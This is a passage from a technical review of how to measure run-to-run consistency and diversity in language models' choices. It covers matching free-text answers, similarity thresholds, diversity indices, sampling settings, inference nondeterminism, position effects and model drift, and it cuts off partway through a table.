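Żatuchin also tested the method on three collections of repeated answers from other teams, which covered political questions and standard benchmarks. Variances from the first ten runs predicted the measured reliability of the averages to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cases. Only ten cases, all from a collection with 100 runs per question, involved averages of more than ten runs (20 or 50), and the prediction held in all of them. No outside data on brand recommendations were available, so the test supports the variance rule but not his figures for brands.

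Five runs can be too few to detect a difference between two prompts, even when reliability across many questions is high. Żatuchin simulated comparing two conditions for one model on one question. With five runs per condition, a standard rank-based test had only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference, defined as a run from one condition scoring higher than a run from the other 47 percentage points more often than it scores lower. An 80% chance of detection required 15 to 25 runs per condition for large differences and at least 30 for medium ones. Cost is rarely a good reason to stop at five, since by his estimate 15 runs of 250 questions on three models cost less than $60.

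These figures are for brand counts and do not apply to overlap scores, but a pilot can also help estimate how many runs overlap scores need. The standard error of the mean overlap is roughly proportional to 1/√R, where R is the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two cells, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Given the variation in GPT-5's runs, the worst-case formula puts the smallest detectable difference at about 0.8 shared picks with 160 runs per cell and about 1.9 with 30.

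## Deciding when two free-text answers are the same choice

When a model answers in its own words, someone has to decide which answers count as the same choice. Suppose a company asks a model for the three main complaints in its customer feedback. One run answers "slow billing", "login errors" and "missing refunds", and the next answers "invoice delays", "login errors" and "rude staff". The runs share one pick and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.2 if "slow billing" and "invoice delays" count as different complaints, but they share two picks and have a similarity of 0.5 if those count as the same complaint. Treating them as the same also lowers the effective number of the six pooled picks from 4.5 to 3.6.

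A *false split* counts one choice as two, which makes the model look less consistent and more diverse than it is. A *false merge* counts two choices as one and has the opposite effect. Loosening a matching rule removes false splits but adds false merges.

### Exact matching and dictionaries

The simplest rule counts two answers as the same only if they use the same words, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It rarely treats different choices as the same, but it counts every paraphrase as a different choice. This matters little when the answer is a single common word, as in Parikh's request for a tree. When answers are phrases, exact matching overstates how unstable a model is, as Bagal and colleagues point out in their study of customer feedback.

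A dictionary reduces false splits by assigning known variants, such as "Van Gogh" and "Vincent van Gogh", to one name. Anyone can inspect and correct it. It still splits variants that nobody thought to include, and it can merge different choices when a name is ambiguous. "Bruegel", for example, could mean any of several painters in one family. A dictionary based on one model's answers may also miss more of another model's variants, which would make the second model look more diverse than it is.

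### Embeddings, thresholds and one-to-one matching

Embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, can match phrases that share no words. Software usually compares two embeddings by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Researchers choose a threshold and count two answers as the same choice if their similarity reaches it.

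A similarity threshold alone can match one answer to several others. If one run lists "billing problems" and another lists "late invoices" and "wrong charges", "billing problems" may be similar enough to match both. *One-to-one matching* allows each answer at most one match in the other run, so these runs would share one pick.

Matched pairs are enough to calculate overlap, but diversity requires categories, because the effective number is calculated from each category's share of the selections. Matched pairs may not form consistent categories. For example, "late invoices" and "wrong charges" may each match "billing problems" but fall below the threshold for matching each other.

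Automatic similarity scores also agree only partly with human judgement. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, had 2,976 people rate how similar in meaning pairs of answers to the same prompt were, on a six-point scale. They compared these ratings with four automatic scores, two based on embeddings and two on shared words. Across all pairs, the rank correlations were between 0.71 and 0.75. They reached 0.91 with one model for questions about a short story, but were 0.51 to 0.70 for prompts from real chatbot users.

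When Wu and colleagues averaged each answer's similarity to the other answers, the best correlation with the human ratings rose to 0.80. A mean over many pairs is therefore probably more reliable than a decision about one pair, but averaging cannot remove an error that affects all pairs in the same direction.

### Categories assigned by a language model

Researchers can also have a language model sort the answers into categories and then calculate selection shares. The model can use context that a dictionary ignores. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which such sorting was about 94% accurate for short factual answers. The most common error was wrongly putting long-winded refusals to answer in different categories.

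A sorting model that is 94% accurate can still distort the scores considerably. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all 100 runs, and the sorting model wrongly puts six of those answers each in its own new category. The agreement between runs falls from 1 to 0.88, and richness rises from 1 to 7. The effective number rises only from 1 to 1.13.

Sorting is harder when the categories are not obvious. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compared human and automatic groupings of errors in computer-generated text, using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 0.63 and 0.73 on synthetic data, but only about 0.15 on real data. Standard clustering algorithms did worse, scoring at most 0.05 on the real data. Two sensible people can also sort the same errors differently, so low agreement does not prove that the automatic groupings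 are wrong.

Wright and colleagues had the same problem when they checked their groups of factual claims. Their annotators rated how well the claims in each group belonged together, but the ratings correlated only moderately, so they discussed the disagreements and brought in a third annotator to settle them. They then tested a language model as a judge, and its ratings correlated at 0.68 with the agreed human ratings. By this measure, grouping the claims by embedding similarity alone produced less coherent groups than their full method.

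### Repeated analysis of customer feedback

Bagal and colleagues applied one-to-one matching to a common business task. They gave eight models 100 anonymized customer-support records and asked for three things: the top five reasons for giving feedback, the top three pain points, and the top feature requests. Each model answered each question ten times. The researchers compared theme names using an OpenAI embedding model and counted two names as a possible match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.82. If several pairings were possible, they chose the one with the most matches and broke ties by the highest total similarity.

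Their main score, *theme churn*, is one minus Dice overlap, which is the fraction of themes across two runs that have no match in the other run. The table shows the average over the three questions. The researchers excluded answers that did not follow the required format.

| Model | Valid answers out of 30 | Theme churn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 | 0.616 |
| GLM 5.2 | 27 | 0.657 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.669 |
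| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.706 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 28 | 0.715 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14 | 0.817 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | 0.877 |

Fable 5 was the most consistent model, but on average only 38% of its themes matched between two runs. For Gemini, 12% matched. Small differences in the table mean little. When Bagal and colleagues collected a new set of answers from Fable 5 for the same records and questions, its churn was 0.552, which differs from the first measurement by more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

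Any score that covers only matched themes needs to be reported with churn. Fable 5 had a perfect score for keeping themes in the same order, but that score excludes unmatched themes and is undefined for pairs of runs with fewer than two matches.

In another experiment, the researchers used 1,000 records and had Claude Opus 4.8 answer in three ways:

- **Direct answers:** the model read all the records and formed its own themes. Churn was 0.765.
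- **Batches:** ten calls to the model each analysed 100 records, and another call combined the results. Churn was 0.841.
- **Stored categories:** the model consulted an existing set of themes, to which an earlier process had already assigned the records. Churn was 0.104.

The researchers tried three prompts for the first two methods and used the one with the lowest churn, so poor prompting is unlikely to explain the gap. The number of records reported for a matched theme was also identical in every pair of runs with stored categories, but differed by 24% on average in the direct answers.

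With stored categories, the task is close to picking from a printed list. The model no longer has to invent the themes, and the same names recur almost word for word, so they are easy to match. But the variation may only have moved to the stage where the categories are built, since Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding them could change the answers. They also measured stability but not accuracy, so a system that always repeats the same wrong answer would have a churn of 0.

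They recalculated the scores with thresholds from 0.76 to 0.90 to see how much the threshold mattered. The table shows churn for direct answers from Fable 5 and for the stored-category system, which ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in this comparison.

| Threshold | Fable 5, 100 records | Stored categories, 100 records | Fable 5, 1,000 records | Stored categories, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
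| 0.76 | 0.357 | 0.000 | 0.439 | 0.148 |
| 0.82 | 0.552 | 0.013 | 0.623 | 0.148 |
| 0.90 | 0.812 | 0.040 | 0.814 | 0.148 |

The stored-category system was more stable than Fable 5 at every threshold, but Fable 5's own score depended heavily on the threshold. For the same answers to the 100 records, Fable 5 changed about a third of its themes between runs at one threshold and four fifths at another. Comparing results across thresholds cannot show which threshold agrees best with what people would call the same theme.

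### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

A threshold is also central to a dispute about how much language models repeat themselves and one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests based on real chats, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. In their main analysis, 25 models each answered every request 50 times. They measured the cosine similarity between whole answers instead of sorting the answers into choices.

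For 79% of the combinations of one model and one request, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues reported that the 25 models' metaphors about time formed "just two primary clusters", one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

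Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline. Two metaphors about time share a topic and a format even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas.

The researchers made this comparison with answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For each of 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 sort 100 answers by core idea. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. When the researchers grouped the answers to 50 requests by embedding instead, pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain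 the same idea.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some of the effect remains. One experiment by Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method intended to increase variety, and 61% of pairs of answers to the same request still scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The remaining effect could be larger than that, because the different-idea pairs also come from language models and may share a style that human answers would not.

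Answers from people would help settle this, but neither group has a usable set. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource one but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

They also measured how well cosine similarity identifies shared ideas. A random pair of answers with the same idea has a higher similarity than a random pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result does not apply directly to the threshold of 0.82 in the customer-feedback study, which used a different embedding model and compared short names instead of whole answers. But it shows why researchers need to test a threshold on the kind of text they apply it to.

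### Counting metaphors about time

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the claim about two clusters without using embeddings. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and Claude Fable 5 labelled almost all of the 750 answers by what they compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5% of them, "sculptor" in 18.4%, "pickpocket" in 16.4% and "weaver" in 13.6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from.

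The answers contained 1,229 metaphors, with an order-1 effective number of 6.23. Among the 617 answers that offered only one metaphor, "river" made up 85.1%, and the effective number was 1.86. At order 2, the effective numbers would be about 3.6 for all metaphors and 1.4 for the single-metaphor answers.

The gap arises because the models could give any number of metaphors, so answers with more metaphors had more weight. Only five of the 15 models gave answers with several metaphors. Of the 37 things to which the models compared time, 26 appeared only in those answers. The 6.23 describes the range of metaphors a reader would see across all the answers, while the 1.86 describes what the models chose when they gave only one.

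A single model can have a large effect on such a count. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, the order-1 effective number was 7.11, but it fell to 2.05 without one model, QwQ-32B-Preview. That model tended to respond with long brainstorming lists, and its 50 answers accounted for 37% of all the comparisons.

The labels were fairly reliable, at least when the same model checked them. A separate copy of Fable 5 relabelled 100 of the 750 answers without seeing the existing labels. Its main label exactly matched one of the original labels for 89 answers, and for all 100 when the researchers counted synonyms as matches. However, two copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

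No rule determines how fine the categories should be. Schaeffer and colleagues merged "scroll" with "book" and "fuse" with "candle", but kept "ocean" and "tide" separate from "river". Merging those two into "river" would raise its share of the single-metaphor answers only from 85.1% to 85.9%. "River" therefore dominates under either grouping, but the exact effective number depends on the labels.

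The count contradicts the description of two clusters, since "weaver" was not even the second most common choice. It also confirms that the models repeat themselves heavily on this topic, but time is an extreme case. When Schaeffer and colleagues had Fable 5 sort metaphors about twelve topics by their main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time and 23% of those about nature.

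### Scores that allow partial similarity

Researchers can avoid a yes-or-no decision by giving each pair of options a similarity between 0 and 1. "Slow billing" and "invoice delays" might get 0.8, for example. If Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between options i and j, the average similarity of two picks drawn with replacement is

S = sum of pᵢ × Zᵢⱼ × pⱼ over all combinations of i and j,

where every option has a similarity of 1 to itself. *Rao's quadratic entropy*, named after the statistician C. R. Rao, is 1 − S, the average dissimilarity of two picks. The order-2 diversity of Leinster and Cobbold is 1/S, which is an effective number. If different options have a similarity of 0, these scores are the same as the Gini–Simpson index and the ordinary effective number.

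Suppose the pooled picks contain "slow billing" once, "invoice delays" once and "login errors" twice. The shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the two billing complaints have a similarity of 0.8 and neither resembles "login errors", then

S = 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.475.

Rao's quadratic entropy is 0.525, and the order-2 diversity is 1/0.475, or 2.11.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose another effective number that needs only the individual answers and the similarity of each pair. Software puts the similarities in a square table, divides them by the number of answers and calculates the table's *eigenvalues*, a set of numbers that here are never negative and add up to 1. The *Vendi score* is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, so it uses the order-1 formula with eigenvalues in place of shares. The score ranges from 1, if all answers are identical,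 to the number of answers, if they are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

In the example, the shares 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 become eigenvalues of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. Because the billing complaints are similar, most of their combined weight is in one eigenvalue, and the Vendi score is 2.35. The table shows how the scores change with how similar the complaints are.

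| Similarity of the billing complaints | Rao's quadratic entropy | Leinster and Cobbold, order 2 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (different complaints) | 0.625 | 2.67 | 2.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.525 | 2.11 | 2.35 |
| 1 (same complaint) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Values from the two methods are not interchangeable. Leinster and Cobbold's order-1 diversity is also 2.11 at a similarity of 0.8, so the difference in order does not explain why the Vendi score differs. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi approach to the other Hill orders.

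These scores remove the threshold, but they depend even more directly on the similarity values. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.805 between one model's answers to the same metaphor prompt. If Z is cosine similarity, this corresponds to an order-2 diversity of only about 1.2. But if answers with different ideas always had a similarity of 0.7, even a model that never repeated an idea could not score above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Raw cosine similarities would therefore make almost any model look very repetitive.

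One remedy is to rescale the similarities so that answers with different ideas score about 0, but the raw similarity that should become 0 varies from prompt to prompt. Across the 15 requests whose answers Fable 5 sorted by idea, the typical similarity between answers with different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81.

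## What makes the choices vary from run to run

A model's choices vary from run to run because the software draws words at random, the options may come in a new order each time, and the arithmetic on a hosted model can change slightly between requests. Changing the prompt or the model adds more variation. All of these can lower the overlap between runs, so researchers can't identify the cause from a low overlap score alone.

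### Temperature and top-p

A language model gives every possible next token a score, z. The software converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula,

p = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens),

where T is the temperature. This is the same as raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so a token that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

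Suppose a model names one of three trees, each a single token, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The table shows how these probabilities change at other temperatures.

| Temperature | Oak | Maple | Birch | Chance that two runs agree | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.46 | 2.17 |
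| 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 | 0.37 | 2.68 |

With top-p, the software keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the top-p value, then rescales those probabilities. In Żatuchin's formulas, this happens after the temperature adjustment, so the two settings interact. With a top-p of 0.75 and a temperature of 1, oak and maple remain, and the effective number (EN) is 1.8. At a temperature of 0.5, oak's probability alone exceeds 0.75, so the model always answers "oak" and EN is 1.

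Both settings act on tokens rather than whole options, which can change the option a model gives most often. Suppose a model answers "birch" with probability 0.45, "red oak" with 0.30 and "red maple" with 0.25. Greedy decoding starts with "red", because its probability of 0.55 is higher than the 0.45 for "birch", and then continues with "oak". It therefore gives "red oak" every time, although "birch" is the most common answer at temperature 1. So a model's answer at temperature 0 is not always its most probable choice.

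The consistency scores also depend on the software making fresh random draws for every run. One way to sample is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) to the logarithm of each token's probability and take the token with the highest total. If two runs of the same prompt use the same random numbers, they give the same answer. In the tree example, the chance of agreement at temperature 1 would rise from 0.46 to 1, although the probability of each tree would not change.

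*Waste Not, Want Not* (De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) uses shared random numbers to make a model's answers to differently worded versions of a question more alike. Roughly halving the temperature would have had the same effect. Shared random numbers would be a mistake in a repeated selection experiment, so researchers who set a random seed, the number that determines all the draws, need a different seed for each run.

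### Models that do not accept a temperature

Many of the leading models of 2026 no longer let users choose these settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many providers.

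Other services accept the setting but ignore it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* describes this behaviour for that model. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes the same behaviour for its successor and suggests that developers adjust the thinking level or fix the output format instead. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and a related setting as ignored.

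For research, a service that returns an error message when it doesn't support a temperature setting is better than one that silently ignores it. If the service ignores the setting, someone who compares runs at 0 and at 1 will collect two samples with identical settings and may conclude that temperature has no effect. Testing the setting first with a prompt known to produce varied answers can help catch this problem. If twenty runs at temperature 0 vary as much as twenty at 1, the service is probably not using the value.

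When no sampling setting is available on every model, researchers have to test each model as its provider runs it. This works for finding out what an AI shopping agent will buy, because customers get the same hidden settings. But it doesn't show whether one model repeats itself more than another because of its own probabilities or because of how the provider samples from them. Chae and colleagues' comparison of ten models has this limitation for any model whose temperature they could not set to 1.0.

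Two models at the same temperature can still differ in how much their choices vary, because training can make one model's probabilities sharper than the other's. For example, a model with tree probabilities of 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022 at temperature 1 chooses each tree with the same probability as the model in the table does at temperature 0.5. Researchers can still study temperature itself by running open-weight models and the sampling software themselves. The definition of a cell should include the reasoning effort, because runs at "low" and "high" effort have different settings.

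### Why temperature 0 still varies on a hosted model

A hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers, can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. This setting amounts to greedy decoding, so the answer should always be the same. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) tested five hosted models at this setting on eight tasks, running each task ten times. A model's accuracy on a task differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. The paper also calculated a best possible accuracy, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and a worst possible accuracy, which requires all ten to be right. The gap between these reached about 70 percentage points.

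An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), gives the results for each task. All eight tasks were multiple choice, so the model picked one option per question in each run. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions about whether a path returns to its start, but for only 50% of college mathematics questions. Mixtral, an open-weight model, did so for 7% of the mathematics questions. The full text of the answers matched less often, and neither model produced ten identical texts for any mathematics question. Longer answers tended to vary more.

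Agreement across all ten runs is a much stricter measure than agreement between pairs. If a model gives its usual answer with probability 0.95 in each run, two runs agree about 90% of the time, but all ten agree only about 60% of the time. The models in the study are also old, but it does show that setting the temperature to 0 on a hosted service does not guarantee the same answer each time, and that the amount of variation depends heavily on the task.

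The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A model adds up many values for every token, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one ranks first. If the model then picks a different token, every later token is based on a different text.

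The order of the additions can change between identical requests because a server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. A user cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the answers seem to vary at random. Another common explanation is that the many parallel units of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects this explanation, because the calculations in a typical language model give exactly the same result when a computer repeats them under the same conditions.

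The company tested this by having one of Alibaba's Qwen models respond 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the calculations with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Atil and colleagues also got repeatable answers when they ran a small Llama model on their own computers without the usual speed optimizations.

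Removing the variation slows text generation. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted batch-invariant calculation, but *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead fills each batch up to a fixed size while the model generates text, so that the faster standard calculations always follow the same order. Splitting a model over a different number of chips also changes the order of the sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes calculations that give identical results even when the number of chips changes.

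In a selection experiment at temperature 1, rounding hardly matters, because a change in the last digits of a probability rarely changes the outcome of a random draw. It matters at temperature 0, where it may be the only source of variation. A consistency score from hosted runs at temperature 0 mostly measures how often the model's top options are nearly tied and how much the server's load varies, so it should not be compared with a score from sampled runs.

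### How a rigid rule can look like exploration

The order of the options can distort the scores much more than rounding. A model might ignore the content of the KAIST list and always pick the first 20 constraints. If the list has the same order in every run, the model's selections are identical, so its mean Jaccard similarity is 1 and its EN is 20. If the researchers shuffle the list for each run, the first 20 constraints are a random sample, so similarity falls to the chance level of about 0.05 and EN approaches 200. A reader might take these scores for a sign of exploration, even though the model is still following the same fixed rule.

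A fixed order has the opposite fault, because the perfect score would look like a strong preference for 20 particular constraints. To tell preference and position apart, researchers can use a *crossed design*, with several runs for each of several orders. For example, 160 runs could be split into ten runs for each of 16 orders. This gives 720 pairs of runs with the same order and 12,000 pairs with different orders, and researchers calculate the mean overlap separately for each kind. The table shows what to expect from four invented models that pick 20 of 200 constraints.

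| Behaviour | Mean overlap, same order | Mean overlap, different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first 20 in the list | 20 | 2 |
| Picks 20 at random | 2 | 2 |
| Always picks the same 20 constraints | 20 | 20 |
| Has preferences, but position also matters | 12 | 8 |

The crossed design divides the 18 picks between random choice and perfect repetition into three parts:

- **Sampling:** 20 minus the same-order overlap. This is the variation that remains when the entire prompt is fixed.
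- **Order:** the same-order overlap minus the different-order overlap.
- **Preference:** the different-order overlap minus 2. Divided by 18, it is Kuncheva's index for runs with different orders.

For the last model in the table, these parts are 8, 4 and 6 picks, or 44%, 22% and 33% of the total. The division works because the expected overlap for one order is the sum of the squared selection frequencies under that order, while the expected overlap between orders is the sum of the squared average frequencies. The difference is the variance of the frequencies across orders, summed over all options, so a negative estimate can only come from estimation error.

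Jung and colleagues used a new order for every run, so their experiment can only compare runs with different orders. GPT-5's runs with the Quality-focused instruction shared 9.5 picks, so preference accounts for 7.5 of the 18. The other 10.5 could come from sampling, order or both. For Qwen-Max with the Basic instruction, preference accounts for only about one pick. Its scores are consistent with a model that chooses almost at random or one that closely follows the order of the list.

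If researchers have recorded the order of the options in each run, they can check for the simplest position effects without new runs by counting how often the model picks from each place in the list. In the KAIST task, a model without a position effect would pick from each of the 200 places in about 10% of runs. A model that takes the first 20 options would pick from those places in every run and never from the rest. This count can miss effects that depend on neighbouring options, such as when a model skips a constraint because it has just read a similar one. The crossed design includes these effects in its order component.

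Runs with the same order are not independent, so the jackknife should leave out a whole order at a time and the bootstrap should resample whole orders. With only three or four orders, the estimate of the order component will be very uncertain, however many runs each order has.

### How large position effects are

Studies from 2026 suggest that an option's position in a list can strongly affect whether a model picks it, but that the effect varies widely between models and tasks. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), the study closest to choosing from a long list, tested models on questions with up to 160 possible answers. The correct answers were spread evenly over the list, but the models' picks moved towards the beginning as the lists grew longer. This also happened when the researchers reversed the numbering, so it was not simply a preference for low numbers.

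The order of the options can affect a model's choice even when the list is short. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best image from a small set for each of 300 prompts. It took the first image 44.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for a chooser without a position preference, and it changed its choice for 54% of the prompts when the images were reordered. The share of first images rose to 51.8% when arbitrary codes replaced the labels A, B, C and D.

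With two options, testing both orders shows which choices depend on position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) did this in 27 tests in which models chose between texts. Position decided between 8% and 84% of choices, depending on the test, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose product descriptions it had written itself in 83% of the comparisons where order did not affect its choice, but in only 63% of all comparisons. The choices that position decided pulled the overall figure towards 50%, the result for a model that always chooses the first text.

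In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses that reflected different cultures, and each response appeared in every position equally often. The overall association between position and choice was negligible by a standard measure, although the first position was somewhat more popular. When models chose one culture's response, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, where 10% would be expected. The association measure combined all 17 models, so opposite preferences in different models could have cancelled out.

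An option's position probably matters most when the options are close to a tie. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that models are sensitive to order when they are uncertain between their top two or three answers. If so, order should have an especially strong effect on choices in the KAIST task, because many of the 200 usable story constraints on its list are nearly tied. Only a crossed experiment on that list could show how large the effect is.

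### Changing the prompt

All runs in a cell share one instruction, so their overlap doesn't show how the choices would change with different wording. Żatuchin therefore treats wording as a separate source of variance, alongside sampling, the choice of model and changes over time. A model could make nearly the same picks in every run with one wording and different but equally stable picks with another. Researchers can detect this by writing several versions of the instruction with the same meaning and comparing the overlap within each version with the overlap between versions, as in the crossed design for orders.

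Small changes can greatly alter the text of an answer. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) calculated the Jaccard similarity of the words in repeated answers. The table shows the means for two small models.

| Model | Same prompt, temperature 0 | Reworded prompt, temperature 0 | Same prompt, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
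| llama3.1-8b | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

Swapping in synonyms and making other minor changes lowered similarity about 70% as much as raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 did for gpt-4o-mini, and about 36% as much for llama3.1-8b. These figures probably overstate the effect on choices, since two answers can recommend the same thing in different words.

In their reply to the claim of an "Artificial Hivemind", Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether prompts that directly ask for variety make models less repetitive. They wrote five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor. One added only the word "creative", another cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then do something else. They collected 50 answers for each combination of the six prompts, 12 topics and 15 models.

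All five alternatives increased embedding-based diversity. One of the scores was *effective rank*, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread over, using the same order-1 formula as the Vendi score. The poet prompt raised the average effective rank of a single model's answers from 17.4 to 28.9, and the effective rank of all 15 models' pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers do not explain the gain, because the prompt with the largest increase produced the shortest answers.

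The evidence for a wider choice of ideas is weaker. When a language model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, and the change was not statistically significant. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the model could classify. But the share it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and those answers might have contained new ideas or the old ones in more obscure language. Much of the increase in effective rank may therefore reflect more varied expression.

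Fixed lists avoid that ambiguity. With them, the effect of asking for originality depends on the model. The KAIST group's Creativity-focused instruction made GPT-4.1 more repetitive and GPT-5 less repetitive. Żatuchin's lottery results also changed sharply with small differences in wording, so a score from one prompt is weak evidence about how varied a model is in general.

### Changes to the model over time

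A model's name does not always refer to the same model. On October 8, 2026, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many providers offer dated versions, or *snapshots*, that are supposed to stay the same, but Żatuchin warns that a provider can still change how it batches requests, how precisely it stores the model's numbers, or which safety filters it applies. Such changes over time are called *drift*. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an early example from Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

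Drift during data collection makes a model look less consistent than it was at any one time. Suppose the model changes after 80 of 160 runs. If runs from the same period share ten picks on average and runs from different periods share four, the mean over all pairs is about seven. Drift can also create false differences between models if researchers finish all the runs for one model before starting the next. Collecting one run from each cell in turn is safer because all cells then cover the same period.

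Researchers can check for drift by dividing the runs by date and comparing the overlap within periods with the overlap between them. They then assign the runs to periods at random several thousand times and see how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. They can also repeat an old cell a few weeks later and compare the new runs with the originals in the same way.

Żatuchin recommends two other checks. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the distribution of a number that each run produces, such as how many brands an answer mentions, between two periods. The *Population Stability Index* compares selection shares:

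sum of (a − b) × ln(a/b),

where a and b are an option's shares in the two periods. If the shares of three trees change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the index is about 0.09.

Chance alone can raise this index when the list of options is long. If a model picked 20 of 200 options at random in each run and its behavior never changed, comparing two periods of 80 runs would give an index of about 0.2. The index is also infinite if an option appears in only one of the periods. Researchers should therefore merge the rarest options into one group, then compare the index with the values they get by randomly reassigning runs to the two periods, rather than with a fixed cutoff. With an open-weight model, they can prevent most drift by keeping the model file, software and hardware unchanged.

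## What the scores say about a model's behaviour

A mean overlap well above chance shows that a model picks some options more often than others. It doesn't show which options these are, why the model picks them, or whether other models favour the same ones. Claims that a model has its own character, gives reliable answers or lacks imagination therefore need other evidence.

### Recognizing a model by its choices

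If models have stable profiles, we should be able to tell which model made a selection. Chae and colleagues tested this on 300 selections of 20 story constraints, with 30 selections from each of ten models. For each selection, a program found the five most similar among the other 299 and used them to guess the model. It was right for 152 selections (50.7%), compared with 10% for random guessing. Using one, three or seven neighbours gave similar results. When the researchers shuffled the model names 5,000 times, accuracy averaged 9.5%.

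The overall figure hides large differences between models.

| Model | Mean Jaccard | Selections recognized, out of 30 | Other models' selections credited to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.405 | 30 | 37 |
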